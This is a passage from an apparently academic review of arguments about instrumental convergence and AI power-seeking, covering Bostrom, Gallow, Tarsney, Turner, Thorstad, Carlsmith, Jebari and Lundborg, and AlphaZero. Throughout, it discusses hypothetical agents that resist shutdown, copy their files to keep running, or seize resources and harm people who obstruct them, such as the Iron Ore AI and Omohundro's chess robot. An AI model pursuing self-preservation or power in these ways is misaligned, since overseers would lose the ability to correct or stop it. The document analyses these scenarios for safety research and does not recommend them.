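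Bostrom claims only that survival and resources are useful for a wide range of goals, and this does not refute him. But Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he says, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, spending the afternoon improving its own mind or hoarding resources would make you wait longer.

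Gallow then asks what Sia will probably do if its desires are a random sample. He proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as *B* to *A*. With three or more options, though, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, and he finds three such biases. He uses "bias" to mean only that Sia has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing a certain option from *n* options.

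Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that might lead to any of many worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to be middling. An act that leads to one known world has that world's value, which may be very high or very low. The best of several acts is more likely to be one with an extreme value. Gallow proves this on the further assumption that the values of worlds follow a normal distribution. The effect can be modest. In his example with three acts, Sia's probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

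Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. Changing them leads to one particular world, while keeping them lets Sia choose the better of two others. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50 per cent likely to keep them. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is two thirds.

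By the same reasoning, Sia is biased towards choices that leave more options for later. For example, Sia might play a game in which it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It will take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the later ones. If there are ten prizes and it has no reason to hurry, it will take the first about one time in ten.

Bostrom's list of convergent means includes keeping one's desires, but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because Sia cannot know what it would choose once it was cleverer. A bias towards having more choices also does not amount to a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face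 the same choice again. Most of the plans open to Sia begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, it will probably play.

### Objections to the random sample

A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, the earlier draft of Gallow's paper, objected that he compares the wrong things when a decision has many steps. Suppose a plan is a list of a million actions. Any plan that begins by improving technology may be exactly as likely to beat a given rival plan as to lose to it. Almost all of the *best* plans could still begin that way, because better technology makes every later action more effective. Bostrom's thesis is about that first step, and comparing two complete plans does not show how likely it is.

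The objection is logically correct, and Gallow's own bias towards keeping choices open is an example of the same phenomenon. Earlier in the exchange, Gallow had answered a rougher version of the objection by describing two competing biases. More plans begin with a step that leads to many choices, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter then removed both biases by altering the example so that improving technology added no new choices and nothing was left to chance. Gallow's paper therefore shows that the case for most of Bostrom's list is incomplete, but not that the list is wrong.

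Other commenters objected to Gallow's assumption that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent. If you like a world, you will probably like another that differs from it by one grain of sand. Under Gallow's assumption, how much Sia likes the first world doesn't help predict how much it likes the second. This makes his typical Sia a strange example of something with a goal. An agent with a desire in the strong sense aims at an outcome and will accept many ways of reaching it, so it gives similar values to many different worlds. One commenter thought the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one our actual training methods produce. Gallow had already asked his critics which distribution they would prefer, and said he had chosen the most natural one he could find to be charitable to Bostrom.

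### Tarsney on power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Gallow doubts. His assumptions about how desires are distributed are weaker than Gallow's, since he does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent. His agents maximise expected utility, and he draws their utility functions from any distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out no region of possible functions. He requires that functions giving every outcome the same value have probability zero, because a system with such a function has "in effect, no final goals" and does not seem to be a genuine agent. Gallow's sample also excludes such indifferent agents, but only as a side effect of continuity.

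On his account, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. In the clearest case, the stronger position offers every distribution that the weaker one does and a little more in every direction. Tarsney proves that a randomly generated agent will then choose the stronger position with probability 1. In the stronger position, the agent can start from the best distribution available in the weaker one and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This step is where the proof needs the agent to want something, because it would fail for an agent that found no outcome better than any other.

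If the stronger position adds possibilities and takes none away, the agent is more likely to choose it than the weaker one, but not certain to. Tarsney also considers looser rankings, which count how much an agent can control, regardless of which outcomes it controls. The more powerful option is still the more likely choice under some of these rankings, but under another we can say only that it is at least as likely as the alternative.

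Survival seems to fit the pattern because it adds possibilities. A destroyed agent can do nothing, while a surviving agent can do nothing or do something else. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation, which can hide cases like the agent in the table that wants to stop when asked. If that agent resists the engineer and then sits idle, the result differs for it from stopping, because it cares about having obeyed, and resisting has removed that possibility. Gallow allows for desires of this kind, since his worlds include facts about which act Sia performs. Tarsney leaves preferences about the agent's own actions for later work, but suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

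Gallow also proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, will choose the first position and rule out the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, will choose the second and raise the probability of the good outcome, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. To know which position a random agent is likely to choose, we have to know something about its desires.

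This matters less if the agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and coming close is almost as good. He expects such power to tempt most of these agents, unless seeking it has serious downsides or they can already expect to do very well without it. But if AI agents live in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it is risky, we may learn little about what they will do from the general truth about power. How well we can predict Sia's behaviour from convergence therefore depends on its opportunities as well as its desires.

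Even when an agent wants more power, it need not take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza. Everyone wants mushrooms and green peppers, but would defer to anyone who suggested other toppings. Each person therefore has absolute power over the pizza. People come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

### Turner's theorems and Thorstad's doubts

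Some AI researchers had already proved theorems about power in the setting of reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system receives rewards for what it does. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. They define the power of a state *s* as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions *R*:

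Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from *s*, and γ is a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot affect the reward of its current state, and the fraction keeps the total within bounds. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state forever or move permanently to one other state, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

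The theorem about shutdown depends on counting reward assignments. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and cares only about its long-run average reward. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for models that represent shutdown as a state with no exit. The result applies even to the video game Pac-Man, where most ways of assigning rewards under the existing rules make it optimal not to die straight away.

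So the convergence here holds for most rearrangements of a reward function, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others. The result also assumes an agent that acts optimally for some reward function. If every state has the same reward, there is only one arrangement and every policy is optimal, so no tendency follows. In May 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier post on the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

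Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems would not establish the forecast of catastrophe even if we accepted the model. Even if power would help many agents achieve their goals, it does not follow that many agents will pursue it, or that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, a theorem about avoiding shutdown does not establish that a machine would accept the ruin of humanity in order to stay on.

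He then argues that the same counting argument can also predict harmless behavior. He replaces the single state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it has entered, where it might count sheep. In the example with four states, if ten Dreamland states replace the off state, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 out of every 13 arrangements. By the reasoning that led us to expect resistance to shutdown, we should now expect the agent to go and count sheep. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same and value them alike. This is a natural reply, but it gives up the assumption behind the shutdown result, that we can predict what an agent will do by counting states.

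Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. We can swap these two values on paper, but this does not show that he could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would produce many more arrangements that favour a crime, but would hardly make him more dangerous. To learn how likely a machine is to have values that favour resistance, we need to know how it acquires its values, which the model of Turner and colleagues does not represent.

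That objection concerns which goals a machine will have. Thorstad also mentions, but does not pursue, a more basic challenge. Many arguments for convergence assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising for them, and he says this may not be obvious. Rearranging an agent's values cannot answer this challenge, because the system may have no values to rearrange.

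## Carlsmith's report: goal pursuit argued for as a separate premise

Thorstad left open whether future systems will have goals at all. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that many of them will, and his argument does not depend on the meaning of "intelligence". He uses that word loosely for abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and in a footnote he excludes broader meanings such as "achieving objectives". This rules out Omohundro's definition, under which a system is intelligent only if it is attempting to accomplish some goal. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any human in Carlsmith's sense, and it would still be an open question whether it pursues anything. For example, it might use its ability to plan only to write plans for other people.

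He then defines three properties separately. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if these models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power, including what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. He calls a system with all three an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

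We can describe the program at six o'clock in Carlsmith's terms, though it had no place on Bostrom's graph. It did no agentic planning before we gave it a calculation to finish, so it was not an APS system then, however capable we made it. Whether people will build systems that do plan is therefore a question about engineering and economics.

Carlsmith's example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A machine also counts as an agentic planner if we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives, even if it doesn't work the way a person does. Thermostats, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and robots that twitch at random fail this test. The test therefore excludes most things that have desires only in the weak sense. A language model that writes a business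 plan in response to a prompt also fails, unless it chooses its words to achieve some outcome.

But the definition requires less than a desire in the strong sense. The objectives need not be long-term or stay the same from one situation to the next. A system meets the definition even if it plans only when given a task and has no objectives between tasks.

### The six premises and their probabilities

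Carlsmith uses these definitions in an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070. In 2021 he gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
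| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable, and his low and high estimates for each premise gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent without publishing new figures for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not come from the six premises, so we cannot compare it directly with the original 5 per cent.

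The premise about incentives fills much of the role that the pairing assumption had in the argument from Bostrom's theses. Carlsmith gave it a one in five chance of being false, but he doubted other premises more. Setting it to 100 per cent and leaving his other estimates alone raises the product of his estimates only from about 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. Also setting the feasibility of APS systems to 100 per cent raises it to about 9.9 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the goals will be bad and whether people will correct the problem in time.

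### Why people might build planners

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants a table that burns. Similarly, there could be an incentive to build machines that pursue goals even if customers care only about the work the machines do.

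Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of goal pursuit. People want to sell products, run experiments and win elections, and each of these involves bringing about a particular outcome in a complicated world. When the situation is new and there is little room for trial and error, it helps to have a model of what each action would lead to and choose between them on that basis. Planning may even help a system that only makes predictions, because it has to decide which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Tarsney argues that systems that carry out complex plans on their own could be enormously valuable because they can substitute for human labour.

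This does not show that every valuable task needs a planner. Translating a text or classifying a protein apparently does not, and a specialised factory machine may need very little understanding of the world outside the factory. Carlsmith also thinks people have a poor record of predicting that a machine will need some ability for a task because humans use it. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it. He says he would be substantially comforted if planning turned out not to be especially useful.

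Engineers could also divide the work among several systems. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning this way. One system generates plans. Others predict how each plan would affect earnings, predict whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and break it into smaller jobs. None of these systems needs to be trying to increase the company's earnings, but together they plan in pursuit of that objective. As with Armstrong's Oracle, the goal comes from how someone has connected the parts. Dividing the work lets a human check a plan before it is carried out, though Carlsmith expects companies to feel pressure to remove slow human steps.

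His next reason is that engineers may end up building planners even for tasks that don't require planning. They have little training data for many useful tasks, so building one system that learns new tasks quickly may be more efficient than automating each task separately. The best way to get such a system might be to train planners with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt them to particular jobs. A customer who wanted only a good translator might then get one that also plans, because it was trained to plan before it was adapted to translation.

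Carlsmith's last reason is that planning could appear without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers train a system to predict text. If making and carrying out plans helps with prediction, a sufficiently sophisticated system might come to do this internally, and its designers might not be able to tell. Of the three reasons, this is the closest to a claim that goals arise from intelligence itself. But it still depends on training, because the planning appears only if it improves performance on whatever the engineers reward.

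Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a stronger version in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that systems that succeed at hard tasks come to behave as if they want things. Hard tasks tend to involve unforeseen obstacles. A system that stops at the first obstacle will fail, so a process that selects for success will favour systems that look for another way. In an older remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky gives natural selection as a precedent. Evolution involves no planning, but it selected for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced human beings, who make plans.

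"As if" means more here than it did in Omohundro's theorem. The twitching creature behaves as if it wants to twitch, but it cannot find its way round an obstacle. A system that overcomes many kinds of unforeseen obstacle has something close to a desire in the strong sense, whether or not we call it wanting. What the system would desire is less clear. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet many of them use birth control. A system could also be very persistent at each task it is given without wanting anything once the task is over, so experiments on training are needed to find out how far such persistence extends beyond individual tasks.

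### The cost of inconsistency

Carlsmith tries not to rely on the idea that agents maximise a utility function, so he does not use another common argument for expecting systems to have goals. According to that argument, inconsistency wastes resources, as it does for Omohundro's driver who goes in circles, and repeated corrections should move a system towards a coherent set of goals.

Rohin Shah objected that even the twitching creature maximises some utility function, and Katja Grace replied for AI Impacts that the losses still create a real pressure towards having goals. After further discussion, they found they disagreed less than it had seemed. Shah accepted that the argument explains how a system that weakly has goals might come to have them strongly. He thought the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly, was poorly supported. He also agreed with Grace that the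 pressure probably disappears for a system with no goals at all, and that nobody knew how strong it was for systems with some.

Pressure to be consistent could therefore make matters worse once an AI has a rudimentary goal for one of Carlsmith's reasons, but it may not push the AI's preferences in any particular direction. Grace imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but says she does not know.

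### How much goal pursuit useful work requires

In 2022 Grace published a list of gaps in the case for AI risk. One is that "goal-directed" has several meanings, and the kind of goal pursuit that companies will pay for may not be the kind that makes a machine dangerous. The danger is clearest for a system that always does whatever best serves a fixed utility function. Such a system has a reason to control anything that affects its goal, which can bring it into conflict with others whose goals look compatible. If one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes could satisfy both, but the agents may still fight over the energy needed to make them.

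No physical system can maximise perfectly, because the calculations would be too long. Grace therefore describes a range of systems. It starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows. A machine far along the range upgrades your house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees. Humans are in between. A system can make an outcome much more likely without taking every opportunity to bring it about.

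Her example of a system near the weak end is a robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". With enough rules, it might tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, and it would have no tendency to become more consistent. In our terms, the robot has a desire for a tidy house only in the weak sense, and, like the thermostat, it would not guard its power cable.

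Carlsmith's point about new situations counts against this example. If a child is standing in the hallway, the robot needs a rule about children, and no designer can write a rule for everything. Customers will pay more for a machine that can handle new situations. But Grace's argument does not require companies to stop at lists of rules. She argues that they have reasons to stop short of building machines that pursue goals with great thoroughness, because such a machine is a bad product if its goal is slightly wrong. Many employers would rather have staff who predictably follow the rules than staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She imagines an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and makes strategic plans, but it does not develop technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because it was not designed to behave that way.

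Grace listed the possibility that people would mostly want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. But companies now sell the general public agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases on a user's instructions, so Carlsmith was right that people would want machines that carry out plans for them. We can't tell from sales whether these agents are near the dangerous end of Grace's range, because an assistant that shops within sensible limits is what she expected companies to want.

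### Whether an assigned task is a desire

Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon by Friday. The airline's website is down, so the agent tries a travel agency. The agency rejects the customer's card, so the agent looks for one that accepts another form of payment. Each time, the agent uses what it has just learned to find another way to achieve its aim, as the man on his way to a closed shop would. During the task, the agent meets most of the requirements for having a desire in the strong sense.

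Two agents could behave identically up to this point and still have different aims. One aims at the customer having a ticket, and the other aims at doing whatever the customer currently wants done. We could tell them apart if the customer wrote to cancel the job. The first agent would treat the message as another obstacle, like the broken website. The second would stop, like the system in the earlier table that wanted to stop when asked. The same distinction applies to the program at six o'clock, which we gave a calculation to finish by morning. It has a reason to copy its files if it aims at the finished calculation, but if it aims at following our instructions, an instruction to shut down removes that reason.

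Either aim may also be short-lived. Carlsmith allows for an agent that plans only while it has a task. Such an agent has a series of aims, each of which ends with its task, and between tasks it has only a readiness to take on the next one. This readiness resembles the disposition to carry out calculations whenever someone submits them, which gives a machine no reason to protect itself. Carlsmith later used the term "goal slot" for a part of a system that holds its goal and could be refilled. In this kind of agent, the slot would be empty between tasks.

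In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out more carefully what it would take for an agent to seek power. Besides planning, the agent must care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might do better with more computers, but it may not have time to break into any. Grace similarly points out that a player who wants to win a timed game of chess should not spend the time raising money for better chess computers. But an agent told to help a company grow over the next five years would have plenty of time. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the unlimited future, but he expects demand for some that work over years.

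He adds that seeking power must also make sense to the agent overall, and says that his earlier work left this too vague. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live in hiding. Money would be useful to her, but her decision also depends on how much she likes her present life, objects to lying and stealing, and fears being caught. An agent that wants to complete its task may likewise have other motives that weigh against breaking the rules to do it. Thorstad made much the same point about robbing a bank.

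Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of his conditions for planning and motivation, but that systems that do not could still do a great deal of useful work. Designers could create one of his conditions, a long time horizon, by accident. For example, they might train an agent to be harmless, and it might interpret this as a goal of minimising harm even in the distant future. No user would have assigned that goal, and cancelling a task would not end it.

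## AlphaZero: whether greater intelligence can give a machine new desires

Carlsmith worried that engineers might give a machine a long-term goal by accident. In another story about AI risk, a program built for one narrow job begins to pursue goals far outside it just by getting better at that job. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg use the belief-desire model to argue that this cannot happen. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

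AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes a chess position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Before each move, the program simulates many ways the game could continue, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. The fully trained version won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.

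### Productive desires

Learning which positions tend to win improves AlphaZero's map of chess, in Jebari and Lundborg's terms, but doesn't give it a new destination. It might still acquire new desires in some other way, so they add a claim about learning, based on the different directions of fit of beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks it is raining can correct that belief by looking out of the window, but looking won't make them want rain unless they already want something connected with it. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that an agent derives new desires from its existing ones or gets them through an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

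The desires an agent can derive depend on how productive its existing desires are. They define productivity as the extent to which a desire "can direct behavior in a diverse set of situations". A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it combines with different beliefs to produce different desires. Combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, for example, it produces a desire to eat the salad. On their account, AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It can derive from this a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but every desire it derives will concern the board.

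A desire to make as many paperclips as possible can produce other desires, though it may sound as narrow as a desire to win at chess. If a machine with this desire came to believe that people would try to stop it, it would want to remove the threat. If it thought that beating AlphaZero would lead to more paperclips, it would want to win at chess. AlphaZero's desire to win at chess cannot make it want paperclips, however well it plays. An unproductive desire cannot produce a more productive one, so a specialised agent that improves itself just becomes better at its speciality.

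A desire's productivity depends on everything it could give rise to, given suitable beliefs. For example, a chess player might want money to pay for lessons. Money is useful in many more situations than chess is, but if wanting to win at chess can lead to wanting money, then wanting to win is at least as productive as wanting money. The claim that unproductive desires give rise only to unproductive desires is therefore true almost by definition. For the same reason, we cannot measure how productive a desire is by watching a system that has few beliefs, since it may not yet have learned anything that would take it into new situations.

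### What the argument rules out

Jebari and Lundborg distinguish two ways a general agent, one that can act in many different kinds of situation, might appear without anyone intending it. In "spontaneous emergence", which they think their argument rules out, a specialised agent turns into a general one as a by-product of becoming more intelligent. In "accidental emergence", researchers build a general agent and mistake it for a specialised one.

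Jebari and Lundborg's example of the accident is Iron Ore AI. It wants to produce pig iron from iron ore, but it has few beliefs and so little intelligence that its creators think it is harmless. It then finds ways to improve its intelligence. It learns that there is ore under people's homes, that removing the homes is the most effective way to reach it, and that people will resist. It soon starts planning how to stop them. These new desires all come from its original desire, which was already productive, so the example is consistent with everything Jebari and Lundborg say about desires.

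They think this scenario is unlikely, because only someone who wanted a general agent would build such a sophisticated machine, but they leave the full argument for elsewhere. The point is less reassuring than they suggest, because Carlsmith gives reasons to expect companies to want planners. A commenter on a reply to their paper asked how anyone could tell an Iron Ore AI from an AlphaZero beforehand, and suspected that the only way was to run it and see. If the difference lies in what a system would do with beliefs it does not yet have, we need to know which desire it has, and we may not be able to learn that from a good record at its present job.

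### Winning at chess or returning a winning move

Omohundro's best-known example is also a chess player, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It would also want money for chess books and tutors, and would resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers as well.

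Jebari and Lundborg can accept all of this. They say AlphaZero does not want to win chess matches, and that if it did, and had suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. So the disagreement is over how to describe the program. Suppose a chess program knows about its plug and could protect it. The descriptions below fit its play equally well, but they differ on whether it would protect the plug.

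| What the program wants | Its moves on the board | Reason to stop someone from unplugging it? |
|---|---|---|
| To return the best move for the position it receives | Strong | No, unless it is still working on a move |
| To win the present game | Strong | Yes, until the game ends |
| To win as many games as possible | Strong | Yes, and also a reason to seek money and opponents |

Omohundro recognises that small differences in a goal can matter. A chess robot might count its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximise the number in that register, it can give up chess and increase the number directly. In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he suggests a utility function equal to the total number of games the program wins in a given future. That goal is about what happens in the world over a long time, and it is very productive.

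We might hope to find the right description by asking which one explains the program's behaviour most simply. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. We can describe a system as a device, by saying which output it gives for each input, or as an agent, by saying which function it optimises. If we start by thinking the two equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

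P(agent | behaviour) = *M<sub>g</sub>* / (*M<sub>g</sub>* + *M<sub>d</sub>*),

where *M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of its behaviour according to a weighted mixture of agent descriptions, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same for device descriptions. In one version of the method, shorter descriptions get more weight. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the target". The network in AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, is a much clearer case. It plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead, and a description of its mechanism would be mostly a huge list of numbers. It is far simpler to say that "it wants to win at the game of go".

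This is a good reason to describe the network as having a goal, but it does not show how far the goal extends. We have observed only its moves in games. "It wants to win" and "it wants to return a winning move" are both short descriptions that fit every game, so watching more games will not help us choose between them.

The program's design is better evidence. AlphaZero estimates the final result of the game, so it does aim at winning, and it does so flexibly, looking for another attack when an opponent blocks the first. On the board, this comes close to a desire in the strong sense. But AlphaZero compares only legal moves and simulates only sequences of positions, and a longer search would look at more sequences of the same kind. For AlphaZero to become Omohundro's robot, someone would have to give it a model of the world outside the game, a way of acting there, and a score that depended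 on what happened there. Jebari and Lundborg's claim about AlphaZero is therefore correct, as is Omohundro's about the robot he describes.

Müller and Cannon imagine an improved AlphaGo, called AlphaGo+++, that falls between these two. They list thoughts it would need in order to be dangerous in the way the standard argument claims, such as that it cannot win at Go if it is turned off, and that it could win by bribing its human opponent with money from a bank robbery. They also list thoughts it must lack for the argument to work, such as that an honest win is more honourable than a bought one, that stabbing a person should be avoided because it hurts them, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to give the machine access to the first set of thoughts but not the second.

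The belief-desire model can explain part of the difference. AlphaGo+++ could believe that stabbing hurts people, and it might need this belief to predict how they would react. But a follower of Hume will say that the belief won't motivate the machine unless it cares about people's pain. Whether it could come to care by reflecting is the same question that divides Müller and Cannon from Häggström.

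But in this model, even if the real AlphaGo could come to believe that it cannot win when it is turned off, that belief would change nothing if the program only wants to return a good move for each position. The same belief makes AlphaGo+++ dangerous because we have imagined it wanting to win by any means, including actions outside the game.

### Training as a source of desires

So far we have considered a finished program that learns new facts or searches further ahead. The principle that desires come only from other desires looks less secure when we ask how the program first got its desires. In *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, Richard Ngo argues that if an AI can acquire a desire in some domain only from a desire it already has there, it could never have acquired its first desire there.

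Ngo's solution is that an agent can acquire desires when something modifies the agent itself, as well as by working out means to what it already wants. On his account, an AI that learns to play the video game StarCraft begins with no desires. It ends up wanting to win because training has changed its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and not because it reasoned from an earlier desire.

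AlphaZero's own training shows how this can happen. According to Silver and colleagues, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> log *p<sub>a</sub>* + *c*‖θ‖².

Here *z* is the actual result of a game and *v* is the result the network predicted, so reducing the first term makes the network's predictions more accurate. The network gives each move *a* a probability *p<sub>a</sub>*, and the search gives it a probability π<sub>*a*</sub>. Reducing the second term brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's. The last term, in which *c* is a constant, keeps the parameters from growing too large.

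The first term corrects something like a belief. The second changes what the program is disposed to do. Game results affect both, because the search relies on predictions that earlier results have corrected. DeepMind's researchers decided that a win would count as +1, and no result could have shown that winning was worth wanting. But the program's experience then shaped its dispositions to act as well as its predictions. Jebari and Lundborg's claim that the world can reinforce beliefs but not desires does not describe this process well.

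One possible reply is that training is an outside influence, which *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* allows for. Its published abstract says that human agents could in principle create general agency in an AI, and denies only that a non-general agent could produce it by improving itself. This reply is consistent, but it depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. Ngo points out that we could also count the trained network and its training procedure as a single system. AlphaZero would then have taken itself from random to superhuman play, using only games against itself. If such a system trained in a complex enough environment, it might develop general agency, and whether we called this spontaneous would depend on our choice of boundary. Ngo adds that Bostrom's own example of agency emerging by itself is an evolutionary search, which is a process of this kind.

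AlphaZero did not develop general agency. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with showing for the first time that a game program can be both general and strong, but only the method was general. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. Each copy's aims stayed within the game it was trained on, and becoming very good at chess did not lead the chess copy to take up shogi. This supports Jebari and Lundborg's view that skill alone does not broaden a desire, but it also suggests that a broader training environment could produce broader desires.

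Their reply to the physicist Max Tegmark has the same problem. Tegmark describes a game in which a computer earns rewards when its character saves sheep in a maze, where a wolf can kill the character. He says the computer acquires a goal of self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg answer that it has merely learned a sequence of moves that scores well, and would not avoid a different predator. This may be true of a computer trained on a single maze. But a computer trained on thousands of mazes with many kinds of predator could not rely on one sequence, and would do better to learn to avoid predators in general. Even then, it would be protecting a character in a maze, which is very different from protecting its own power supply.

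Jebari and Lundborg also accept that natural selection gave animals productive desires, and they describe it as a kind of programmer. They add that evolutionary methods are slow and inefficient unless researchers guide them. This is somewhat reassuring about machines that evolve on their own, but researchers routinely guide the training of AI systems. So the argument gives no assurance about a system still in training, even if it is right about one whose training is over.

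### The sceptics and the coffee robot

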